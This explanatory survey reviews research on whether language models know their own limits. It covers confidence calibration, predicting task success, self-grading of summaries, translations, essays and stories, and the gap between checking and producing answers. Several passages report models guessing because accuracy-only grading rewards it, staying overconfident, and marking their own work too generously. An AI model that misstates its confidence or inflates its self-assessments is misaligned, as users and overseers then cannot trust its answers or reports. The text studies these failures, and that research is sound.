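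### Predicting success at longer tasks

A model that expects to fail at a programming job could ask for help before starting or leave the job to a stronger model. Predicting whether it will succeed involves planning and skill as well as knowledge of facts. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they could solve.

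In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that a model would break even if it accepted every contract. Several models, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, learned from their failures and turned down more contracts, which raised their profits. These models hardly improved at telling which tasks they could do, so most of the gain came from accepting fewer contracts overall.

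Working on a task did not reliably correct a model's expectations either. On longer software tasks, the researchers asked for a new estimate after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, because they slowly gained confidence even on tasks they were going to fail.

Overconfidence persists in newer models. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models read descriptions of command-line tasks and predicted whether they would succeed. On one benchmark, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38 points. On a harder benchmark, the gaps were 15 and 41 points.

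Training can considerably improve a model's judgement of which problems it can solve. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or delegate it. They rewarded choices that matched the model's own record on the problem. For Qwen3-4B on maths, the average F1 over the two choices rose from 0.51 to 0.80, and the model solved problems as well as before. When they instead trained it to copy the correct choices, it kept only 13% of its ability to solve the problems, so it would have to relearn which ones it could solve.

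### Where confidence might come from

A model's sense of which facts it knows may come from the probabilities it calculates as it writes. A language model gives a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next, and a low probability for the answer it chose may be a sign of doubt. In Ackerman's multiple-choice tests, these probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.5 (chance) and 0.75, depending on the model. Kadavath and colleagues point out that free-form answers are harder to assess this way because the same answer can be worded differently. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer, so the probability of either wording understates the model's confidence in that answer.

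Comparing repeated answers avoids this problem if the comparison goes by meaning. *Semantic entropy* groups the answers that mean the same thing and measures how spread out they are:

semantic entropy = − sum over groups of p × log₂(p)

Here p is the share of answers in a group. If all five answers match, the entropy is 0. If they split three to two, it is about 0.97. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give an example where repeating the question would have exposed a guess. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

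Asking a question repeatedly doesn't reveal an error if the model makes the same mistake every time. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions. DeepSeek gave the same wrong answer in all three extra attempts for four of its nine errors, and Sonnet did so for two of its eight. Agreement between answers had an AUROC of 0.77 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Sonnet. Asking for a percentage confidence along with the answer did better, at 0.96 and 0.94. These figures are imprecise because there were so few errors, and the confidence scores also depended on wording. When the researchers asked about the same answers in different words, between 4% and 9% of the scores crossed the 80% mark.

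Agreement between answers did better against other methods on maths than on trivia. Yang and colleagues tested several ways to identify, without training Qwen3-4B, which problems it could solve. Agreement among five answers reached an F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the lowest word probability in a single answer, 0.75 for semantic entropy and 0.80 for training. One possible reason for the difference from trivia is that a model's calculation slips vary between attempts, while it repeats the same false belief each time.

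Researchers have also looked for signs of doubt in models' internal activity. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to break this activity into separate features that people can try to interpret. Some features were active for names the model knew and others for names it didn't. The same features worked for sports players, songs, cities and films. As a check, the researchers tested 283 songs released after the model's training data ended, and the "unknown" features were active more often.

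A signal like this could help a model judge quickly whether to attempt a question, but it doesn't show that the model reports what its internal signals contain. A model can also recognise a name without knowing the answer. For example, it could have read a great deal about a footballer without learning where they went to school.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess partly because tests reward it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by saying "I don't know", so it should guess however unsure it is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

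In their account, the errors begin earlier, when a model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it never learned. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The model could still decline to answer, so OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a short guide to the paper, rejects the idea that such errors are inevitable.

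As a remedy, the researchers propose telling a model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If its probability of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when the model's confidence, p, is greater than the threshold, t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the 2025 paper gives 2, which doesn't fit its own formula). A model that is 80% sure should answer, because it gains 0.2 points on average. One that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average, so it should say it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argued against accuracy-only grading again in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*.

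The arithmetic shows how to get the best score, but not whether real models guess for this reason. An experiment by Ren and colleagues gives some evidence that they do. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B in the usual way on maths problems that all had answers. Its F1 fell from 23 to 13 for recognising its own limits on maths, and from 69 to 21 for recognising unanswerable problems.

They trained another copy on a mixture of ordinary, extremely hard and unanswerable problems. It earned a point for a right answer or the right label and lost a point for a wrong one. It scored zero if it said that an ordinary problem was beyond it, so answering such a problem raised its expected score only if it was more than 50% sure. This copy's F1 for recognizing its own limits rose to 54, and it solved slightly more problems than before. The two copies had different training problems as well as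 different rewards, so the rewards alone may not explain the difference in their results.

Some tests now penalise guessing. The AA-Omniscience index, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and doesn't penalise a model for declining. In November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0, so they were wrong almost as often as they were right (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, according to the company's *All evaluations* page. Claude Fable 5.1 got the most questions right, at 68%, but scored 46, which implies that it got about 22% wrong. Carbon's accuracy was no higher than 66%, so it got at most about 12% wrong. Even among the best models, the one that knows the most facts still isn't necessarily the best at knowing when to decline.

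### Confidence in long answers

A biography or a report can contain dozens of facts, and a single score for the whole text would not tell a reader which ones to check. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared methods that divide an answer into sentences or single claims, score each one, and then combine the scores. One of the simplest has the model answer the same prompt several more times and checks whether the new answers support each claim:

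confidence in a claim = (1/m) × sum over m new answers of P(the answer supports the claim)

Software that judges whether one text follows from another estimates each probability. Suppose a biography states that a chemist was born in Leeds and won a medal in 1962. If four of five new biographies clearly mention Leeds and one mentions the medal, the Leeds claim scores about 0.8 and the medal claim about 0.2. This method did at least as well as more complicated ones. Scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences, which often contain several claims. Removing low-scoring claims also made long answers more accurate.

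The combined score can be misleading. If nine claims score 0.95 and one scores 0.10, the average is still 0.865. A reader needs the individual scores to find the doubtful claim.

A model can also state its confidence in each claim as it writes. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash do this for five claims about each of 20 people, and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The model's average confidence was 92% for the claims Wikipedia supported and 83% for the claims Wikipedia contradicted. Only five claims were contradicted, but the model was at least 90% confident in one of them.

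Even with perfect scores, the doctor in the earlier example would not have known that the summary left out the fainting, because a missing claim gets no score. Some of the methods that Bouchard and colleagues tested pool the claims from all the new answers, so they could pick up the fainting, but only if another version of the summary mentioned it. Even then, the score would measure how consistently the model included the fainting, which is weak evidence of whether a doctor needs to know about it.

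Filtering can create the same fault. If the model had included the fainting but was unsure of the figure, a filter that removed doubtful claims could delete the warning along with the figure. The summary would then score higher for accuracy but be more dangerous to rely on.

Claim scores also don't measure emphasis, because they treat an answer as an unordered set of separate claims. A summary that opened with a minor success and left the main result to the last line would score the same as one that did the reverse. The scores don't measure relevance either, so a true sentence about how the researchers recruited patients can score as highly as a true one about who fainted.

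## How well do models judge the faithfulness, quality and helpfulness of their own work?

To notice that a summary leaves out the fainting, a model has to judge the summary as a whole. Models can do this to some extent. They pick the better of two of their own drafts more often than chance. But they are poor at finding the specific words they got wrong, and there are signs that they rate their own writing so highly that the ratings carry almost no information. Few studies have tested whether a model can tell how helpful a user will find its answer.

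In much of the research on this subject, models judged work by other models or by people. Those results may make self-evaluation look easier than it is, because the models Kadavath and colleagues tested were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers were their own.

### Writing, judging and criticising summaries

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI made the first close study of the question in 2022. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. They trained models on examples from people to do three things: write a summary (*generating*), judge whether a summary has any flaws (*discriminating*), and describe a flaw (*critiquing*). Each model learned all three tasks together, so it could draw on the same knowledge when judging a summary as when writing one.

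The researchers compared five models of increasing capability. People found nothing wrong with over 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with fewer than 15% of the weakest models'. The flaws in the better models' summaries were also harder for a model to describe. Even so, the better models' criticisms of their own flawed summaries were helpful more often, so their ability to criticise grew faster than the difficulty of criticising their summaries. The best model's criticisms were still much less helpful than people's. The researchers also saw no strong reason to expect the trend to continue, and the pattern was less clear on artificial tasks such as sorting words into alphabetical order.

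They then tested whether the criticisms helped human checkers. Each checker read a long passage and a summary, and listed as many faults as possible. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight criticisms from the best model and found about 50% more faults. When the summary was the model's own work, people working alone found a fault in 54% of cases and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7, compared with 78% and 4.9 for people who saw the model's criticisms.

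To test whether checkers simply accepted whatever the model suggested, the researchers had some people write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to spot. Checkers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's help. The writers considered 71% of the criticisms from helped checkers valid, compared with 73% from the others, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest. But even with help, checkers missed more than half of the hidden flaws. The model was also criticising a person's work here, rather than its own.

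Most of the model's criticisms were about missing content, the kind of fault the doctor's summary had. Most of the additional faults people found were minor, but they also found more major and critical ones.

Help from a model can also mislead people. Min and colleagues examined an earlier set of summaries in which human annotators had seen one model's verdict on each sentence before giving their own. When two experts checked a sample, 95% of the annotators' mistakes matched the model's verdict. For their own set, Min and colleagues showed annotators arguments both for and against each sentence being faithful. These annotators were 93% accurate, compared with 80% in the earlier set. The two sets contained different summaries, so showing both arguments may not account for the whole difference.

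### Knowledge that does not reach the criticism

To find out how much of what a model notices reaches its criticisms, Saunders and colleagues needed to put generating, discriminating and critiquing on one scale. They did so by asking how good a summary each ability could deliver:

- For generating, they took one of the model's summaries at random.
- For discriminating, the model wrote two summaries and kept the one it considered less likely to be flawed.
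- For critiquing, the model wrote two summaries and criticised both. People judged how serious each criticism was, and the researchers kept the summary with the less serious one.

One score was how often people preferred the chosen summary to an ordinary one from the same model. A randomly chosen summary would win 50% of the time. Always choosing the better of two would win 75% of the time. The ordinary summary would be the chosen one in half the comparisons, which each count as half a win, and the worse one in the other half, which are all wins.

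Suppose, using invented figures, that the summaries a model chooses by discriminating win 60% of their comparisons, and those chosen using its critiques win 56%. Discriminating is then 10 points ahead of generating, which is one form of the generation-verification gap, and critiquing is 6 points ahead. The 4-point difference between discriminating and critiquing suggests that the model used something in its choice that it did not put into its critiques.

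Discriminating and critiquing both beat generating, except on tasks that a model could not do at all. The models could therefore recognise some of their own poor work, as one would expect if checking work is easier than producing it. On summaries, discriminating also beat critiquing, by about the same amount in weak and strong models. The researchers concluded from this that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't express in their critiques.

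There are other possible explanations. The models had learned from summaries by several people, so a model might recognise a careless writer's style without noticing a specific flaw to report. The method also gave critiquing an advantage, because a model could offer a criticism it had little confidence in and leave a person to decide whether it was right. On two of the four artificial tasks, adding six-digit numbers and answering questions about a text, a checker using the models' critiques chose better than the models did with their own yes-or-no judgements.

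All the results on summaries depend on human judgments, and the experiment with checkers showed how much people miss. If people miss the same kinds of flaws as the model, both will look better at judging than they are.

The models could also use what they knew about a summary's quality without writing it down. Larger models improved their summaries when they revised them using a good criticism, while small models gained little or nothing. But revising a summary several times and keeping the version the model judged best seemed to work at least as well. A developer who only wanted better summaries would therefore have little reason to make a model explain their flaws, but a person deciding whether to trust a summary needs that explanation.

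Later researchers mostly worked on criticism of other models' answers. *RealCritic* (2025) still described self-critique as underexplored. *Critique-RL* (2025) aimed to train a critic both to tell good answers from bad ones and to give useful feedback, the two abilities that diverged on summaries. However, its critic is a separate model from the one that writes the answers, so it doesn't judge its own work.

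### Faithfulness

Summaries offer a fairly direct test because a judge can compare each sentence with the source. Min and colleagues had four models from 2024 rate summaries of news, government reports, medical papers, interviews, meetings and booking conversations. The summaries came from eight systems, including the four models. The table gives the correlation between each model's scores and those of human annotators.

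| Model | Faithfulness, English | Completeness, English | Faithfulness, Chinese | Completeness, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

Surprisingly, the models usually agreed with people more closely about completeness than about faithfulness. But the researchers scored completeness against a prepared list of key facts. Someone who has that list doesn't need to decide which facts matter, and deciding that may be the hardest part of noticing that the fainting is missing.

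The correlations may also overstate how well the models judge. One of the eight systems was mT5, an older model whose English summaries scored only 12% for faithfulness, while the large language models all scored above 83%. A judge can greatly raise its correlation by giving low marks to such obvious failures, even if it misses subtle errors in summaries by good models, including its own.

Min and colleagues compared the marks each model gave its own summaries with the average marks the other models gave them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its own summaries higher than the other models did, and Llama 3.1 70B rated its own lower. Models therefore differ in how generously they mark their own work, but the comparison doesn't show which marks were right, because the other models could have been too harsh or too lenient. It also covers only average marks, so it doesn't show whether a model ranks its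 own summaries correctly.

Models that were better at summarising also tended to be better judges, with a correlation of 0.71 between the two skills across the four models and two languages. If that holds more widely, self-evaluation should improve as models do, although a better model's remaining errors may be harder to spot, as they were in the 2022 study.

Some models judge text more strictly than others. *Real-World Summarization* (2025), a study of short highlights from hotel descriptions and reviews, found that some models consistently reported too many errors and others too few. A hotel company that relied on a model to count the errors in highlights the model had written itself would have the same problem, although the study didn't test self-evaluation.

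Translation is a stricter test of whether models can find their own errors. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) used translations by two open models, Aya 23 and Llama 3 70B, from English into Chinese, Czech, Hindi, Japanese and Russian. Human annotators had already marked the errors, such as Aya 23 translating "kinda anticlimactic" into Russian as "rather anaemic". The researchers gave each model its own translations in a new conversation, without telling it whose they were, and asked how confident it was in them.

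The researchers tried five ways of asking a model to identify uncertain parts of its output. The model could list uncertain phrases, rate each word from 0 to 1, or label each word on a scale from "very uncertain" to "very certain". The other two methods asked about the word fragments that models work with. The best method's average F1 score for finding wrong fragments was 0.17 for Llama and 0.13 for Aya, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for random guessing. A model would score about 0.17 if it found half the errors but nine out of ten of its flags were false alarms.

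No method worked best for both models. Labels for whole words gave Llama its best average score and Aya its worst. Errors were rare, which makes the task difficult. The researchers also counted minor and major errors alike, so the scores don't show whether the models were better at finding serious mistakes. When Llama's confidence was inaccurate, it was usually too low, whereas models tend to be overconfident about whether they can complete programming tasks.

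The probabilities a model calculates as it writes were about as poor a guide to errors as the confidence it stated. A good word can get a low probability because other wordings would be equally good, as with free-form answers to trivia questions. The two measures were only weakly correlated from word to word, with a correlation below 0.2 for every language and method. The model may draw on different evidence for each, although two weak signals could also differ because both are noisy.

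Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied three stronger models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model translated the same human-written texts and then ranked all three translations. For translations into English from languages with little text online, such as Bemba and Aymara, each model ranked its own work an average of 0.30 to 0.44 places higher than the other two models did. For translations from English into those languages, the difference was at most 0.11 places in either direction.

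Like the study of summaries, this one compared each model's opinions with those of other models. The three models disagreed about whose translations were best, but people would have to rank the same translations to show how far each model was wrong.

Human judgments of translation quality are unreliable. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that, for some languages and subjects, models agreed with people more than people agreed with one another. The paper cautions against concluding that models can replace people, because the agreement between people was so weak. Agreement between models and people was especially weak on minor errors. The models weren't specifically asked to judge their own translations, but the same uncertainty would affect any test of self-evaluation that used similar human ratings.

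In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025), GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, detected 58% of its own false statements when it reasoned step by step and 22% when it did not. The model had to rely on what it had learned in training, so the experiment measured factual uncertainty rather than faithfulness to a source.

### Quality

Essays and stories often have no errors to find, so a model has to judge how good the writing is. Few studies compare a model's marks for its own writing with experts' marks for the same pieces, and none appear to do so for design work.

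*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) partly tests this using Estonian school exams. Models marked pupils' essays in nine categories, such as vocabulary and structure, for a total of up to 27 points. On average, GPT-4.1 gave ninth-grade essays 1.7 points more than the human examiners did, and twelfth-grade essays 4.7 points more. It gave essays it had written itself an average of 26.95 points.

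The essays may have deserved high marks, since GPT-4.1 writes more fluently than most schoolchildren. The more serious problem is that its scores would hardly help a teacher find the weakest essays, because an average of 26.95 means that GPT-4.1 must have given nearly all its essays full marks.

The same thing happened with short stories. For *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 stories by people and 100 by recent models, with 20 each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Human readers and an open-source model rated the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities, without knowing who had written them. The table shows some of the average ratings.

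| Quality | Human readers, people's stories | Human readers, models' stories | Model judge, people's stories | Model judge, models' stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |

Readers thought the two groups of stories were about equally good, but found the models' stories more elaborate and more authentic. The judge gave every one of the models' stories a full 5 for creativity, originality, elaboration and value. At most a fifth of these stories could have been its own, so this is mainly evidence about how a model judges other models' work. Still, as with the essays, a judge that gives every story top marks can't identify the dull ones.

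The judge did vary its marks for people's stories, but they correlated weakly at best with readers' marks, at 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Readers' marks for creativity were closely correlated with their marks for novelty and surprise, whereas the judge's were most closely correlated with its marks for elaboration and not at all with those for surprise. Tutone and colleagues suggest that the judge was responding to surface features such as the amount of detail.

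They tested only one judge, and a stronger model might do better. But other research also suggests that models have more difficulty judging single pieces of writing than averages. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, reports that models' ratings agree well with people's about which story-writing system is best, but only weakly or moderately about individual stories. When a model rates hundreds of stories from each system, many of its errors cancel out, but that doesn't help someone deciding whether to read one story more carefully.

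Machine-written text may also be harder for models to judge. *CLIN* (2026) had seven models rate short literary texts in Persian. The models agreed with people considerably less about the overall creativity and emotion of machine-written texts than of human-written ones, but agreement about originality was about the same for both. The researchers did not separately analyze how models rated their own texts.

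Models can also miss differences between people's work. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), human evaluators clearly preferred one teaching assistant's written feedback to another's, while a model rated the two about equally. This is only one pair, but favouritism towards machine-written text can't explain the result, since people wrote all the feedback.

### Open-ended answers on which people disagree

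Some requests have many good answers. If a user asks for a metaphor about time, readers may disagree about which answer is best without any of them being wrong. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied how well automated ratings match human ones in such cases. For each of 50 open-ended requests, they collected ratings from 25 people on each of 15 machine-written answers. They also had 25 people compare ten pairs of answers for each request.

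The researchers tested three kinds of automated rating. For 56 language models, they measured how probable the model found each answer. They also used six *reward models*, which developers use to score answers when training other models, and four models that gave marks in the usual way. They compared the ratings with the average human rating, first for all the answers and then for those on which people disagreed most. For pairs of answers, they measured disagreement as

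disagreement = 1 − (votes for the more popular answer + half the ties) / all votes

If 12 people preferred one answer, 9 preferred the other and 4 called it a tie, disagreement would be 1 − (12 + 2)/25 = 0.44. If everyone preferred the same answer, it would be 0.

All three kinds of rating matched people's ratings less well when people disagreed or when the answers were of similar quality. Jiang and colleagues think this is because developers mostly train models on examples where one answer is clearly better. They warn that if people like two answers equally but a reward model scores one higher, training will push other models towards that answer for no good reason.

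Part of the drop may be statistical. Any rater's correlation with the human average will tend to fall when the answers are nearly equal in quality, just as height predicts weight well among adults in general but poorly among adults who are all within a centimetre of each other. The average of 25 ratings is also less precise where people disagree. One way to test this explanation, as in He and colleagues' study of software work, is to check whether a person in the model's place would show the same drop.

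The study did not separately examine how models rated their own answers, but another of its results suggests that this would be difficult. The researchers had 25 models each answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times, and measured how similar in meaning each model's answers to the same request were. The average similarity was above 0.8 for 79% of model-request pairs, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. When asked for a metaphor about time, most of the models said that time is a river. A model comparing several of its own drafts will therefore often have to choose between nearly equal answers, which is where automated ratings agreed least with people's.

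Asking a different model for a second opinion may not help much. Answers from different models were also very similar, with average similarity scores between 0.71 and 0.82. If models share ideas about what a good answer looks like, they may miss the same flaws when they judge one, although the study compared only their answers, not their judgments.

### Helpfulness

The most direct test of whether a model can judge its own helpfulness would be to have it predict, after each answer, how the user will rate it, and then compare the prediction with the actual rating. This would be simple to run, and chatbot companies already routinely collect ratings from users, but no such test seems to have been published. Several recent studies come close to it.

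In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026), a model predicts how satisfied a user was, on a five-point scale, with an AI overview, the short machine-written answer that a search engine shows above its results. The model receives the question, the overview and a record of what the user did. It interprets each action as a sign of satisfaction, dissatisfaction or neither, then gives an overall score. The overview need not be the model's own work, and the model has evidence of the user's reaction, which an author doesn't have when deciding whether an answer is good enough to send.

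An assistant in *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) predicts what the user will say next and uses the prediction to revise its own answer. If a student seems likely to ask for another example, the explanation probably needs one. Another model scores each prediction from 0 to 1 by how well it matches the purpose, details and tone of what the user actually said. The prediction has to be in the user's voice, and a description such as "the user will ask for clarification" scores zero.

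Predicting a user's reply is different from predicting a rating, because a satisfied user may ask a follow-up question and a dissatisfied one may just leave. But a predicted reply could be more useful than a predicted score, because it can show what is missing. For example, predicting that a doctor will ask about side effects would identify the fault in a trial summary, while predicting three stars out of five would not.

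Evidence from a related task suggests that models may have only a small advantage in judging how their own answers will be received. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) had models predict their own behaviour. The correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was 0.04 when they saw only an abstract description of the behaviour, 0.19 when they saw a record of their past behaviour, and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same records, predicted the models' behaviour better than they did themselves, with a correlation of 0.28. The models had no better insight into their own records than into another model's.

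A model might predict people's reactions better than it predicts its own behaviour, so the result may not carry over. If it does, a company that wants to know which answers will disappoint its users could do just as well by asking a second model that has seen past ratings.

Even a good prediction of the average rating could be wrong for the person who asked. Suppose half the readers of an answer would give it 5 and the other half 2. A model that correctly predicts the average, 3.5, is still off by 1.5 points for every reader. To do better, it would need information about which kind of reader is asking.

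## Why is checking an answer easier than producing it for some tasks and not for others?

Most people can check a completed Sudoku in a couple of minutes by looking for repeated numbers, even if they couldn't have solved it. But someone who doesn't know a stranger's birthday can't check a proposed date any better than they could supply one. The *generation-verification gap* is the difference between how well a model checks answers and how well it produces them. A model can improve its work by reviewing it when the gap is large, but a second look is unlikely to help when there is no gap.

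### Recognising, checking and appreciating

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three kinds of gap. A *factual* gap is the difference between recognising a fact and recalling it. Someone who can't name the capital of Australia may still pick Canberra from a list. A language model can check a fact with a single word, "true" or "false", but it may need several words to give an answer, and any of them can be wrong.

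Some tasks have a *computational* gap between finding a solution and checking it. As a Sudoku grid gets bigger, the work of solving it grows far faster than the work of checking it, at least with known methods. Long arguments are similar. A model that writes a proof has to find a chain of steps that leads to the conclusion, while a model that checks one only has to see whether the steps are valid (*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, 2026).

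A model can even learn to check solutions without learning to produce them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves this for one way of turning a language model into a checker. The model can learn to separate right solutions from wrong ones while its probability of writing a right one rises by no more than a fixed multiple. For example, if the multiple were three, a probability of one in a billion would rise to at most three in a billion.

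Some calculations are no easier to check than to do. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on several kinds of problem, including multiplying two four-by-four grids of numbers. The obvious way to check the result is to do the multiplication again.

An *aesthetic* gap is the difference between being able to tell good work from bad and being able to make good work. A reader can admire Shakespeare's prose without being able to write anything like it. Davidson had earlier found that models can prefer a stronger model's answers to their own. This kind of gap is the hardest to study, because there is no answer key and no way to trace good taste to particular sentences in the training data.

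### Where summaries and advice fit

Davidson and colleagues don't apply these three kinds to faithfulness, quality or helpfulness, and the fit is loose.

| What the model judges | Most similar gap | Where the similarity ends |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to a source | Computational | Writing a faithful sentence is often no harder than checking one |
| Correctness of a program or proof | Computational | Some checks mean doing the task again |
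| Completeness | Partly computational, partly aesthetic | The checker has to reread the source and decide what matters, just as the writer did |
| Clarity and style | Aesthetic | Clarity has some plain tests, such as whether a reader can follow the instructions |
| Helpfulness | Aesthetic | The answer depends on facts about the reader that the model may not have |

Checking faithfulness differs from checking a remembered fact because the model can consult the evidence, either the source or a log of its actions. But having the evidence isn't always enough. The translation models that Marashian and colleagues tested could see the original text and still found few of their own errors.

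The gap between checking and producing may be smallest for completeness, because finding an omission takes most of the work of writing the summary. A checklist with the entry "harms" would make it much easier to notice that the summary left out fainting. *VeriHarness* (2026), a paper on models that check their own work on long tasks, lists such aids among the reasons a model can catch its own errors. Checks written by people and procedures learned from earlier failures can reveal a requirement that all of the model's attempts missed.

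### When a check is better than none

A checker's accuracy can be misleading, because it depends on how many of the answers are wrong. If nine answers in ten are right, a checker that approves everything is 90% accurate. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the accuracy that a checker would get by always giving the more common verdict:

corrected score = (1 − α) × A + α × R − max(α, 1 − α)

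Here α is the share of candidate answers that are wrong, A is the share of right answers the model accepts, and R is the share of wrong answers it rejects. The first two terms add up to the model's overall accuracy.

Suppose a model's verdicts are 80% accurate and half the candidate answers are wrong. Always giving the same verdict would be 50% accurate, so the corrected score is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, and the check is useful. Now suppose the verdicts are 88% accurate but only one candidate in ten is wrong. Always saying "right" would be 90% accurate, so the score is 0.88 − 0.90 = −0.02. By this measure, the second checker is slightly worse than always saying "right", even though its verdicts are more accurate than the first checker's.

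An overseer might still want a checker that is less accurate than approving everything. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a checker that rejects 80 of the wrong answers and 100 of the right ones is 88% accurate, while approving everything is 90% accurate. But a person who reviewed the 180 rejected answers would find 80 errors, leaving only 20 among the other 820, whereas approving everything would find none. The corrected score counts missed errors and false alarms equally, which suits someone who wants correct verdicts but suits an overseer less well if missing an error is much worse than reviewing a good answer.

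### Teaching models invented facts

To study how a factual gap develops, researchers need to know how often a model has seen each fact, but companies rarely disclose enough about their training data to show this. Davidson and colleagues therefore invented 150 facts, such as that the drug Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote each fact in ten ways and trained eight open models on the sentences, using a smaller and a larger model from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families.

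After each pass through the training sentences, the researchers asked the models to supply the missing half of each fact and, separately, to say whether a proposed answer was right. They phrased the second question both as "is this correct?" and as "is this incorrect?" so that a model couldn't do well just by agreeing. The training sentences contained no questions of either kind.

All eight models learned to check the facts before they could produce them. For a time, a model could check answers at well above chance while producing almost no right ones. The gap usually closed with more training, although the smaller Phi-4 model still had one at the end. The usual measure of training progress, how well the model predicts the training sentences, improved steadily throughout and didn't show when the gap opened or closed.

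The tests may have made checking look somewhat easier than it is. The paper's appendix describes wrong candidates that pair the invented drug with a real disease, such as malaria. A model could reject those using what it already knew about malaria. Telling Blue Striped Axzazari from another invented disease would have been harder.

The researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences based on Wikipedia. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to check them declined more slowly and levelled off well above zero. Larger models kept more of their ability to check the facts, as did models that had trained on them for longer.

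In the last experiment, Davidson and colleagues rewrote the training sentences to give each fact a new answer. The models began producing the new answer instead of the old one, but they accepted both when asked to check, which the researchers call a "multi-verse" state. The models had never read that the old answer was now wrong. News reports often leave this out too. For example, a report on a company's new chief executive may not say that the previous one has left. A model checking an out-of-date report might therefore approve a name that it would no longer produce.

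### Share prices, basketball and the lottery

Davidson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in commercial models from OpenAI and Google. They couldn't control what these models had read, so they chose real facts with different amounts of written coverage: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, NBA basketball scores, and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. The models tended to fail at both producing and checking the most obscure facts, to be better at checking than producing facts with more coverage, and to do both well with the most widely reported ones.

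The table gives averages over the three sets of facts. The last column gives the corrected score for the case where half the candidates are wrong, as in this test.

| Model | Produces the right answer | Gives the right verdict | Difference, in points | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 28 | 0.23 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 33 | 0.13 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | 39 | −0.11 |
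| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 18 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 20 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 31 | 0.17 |

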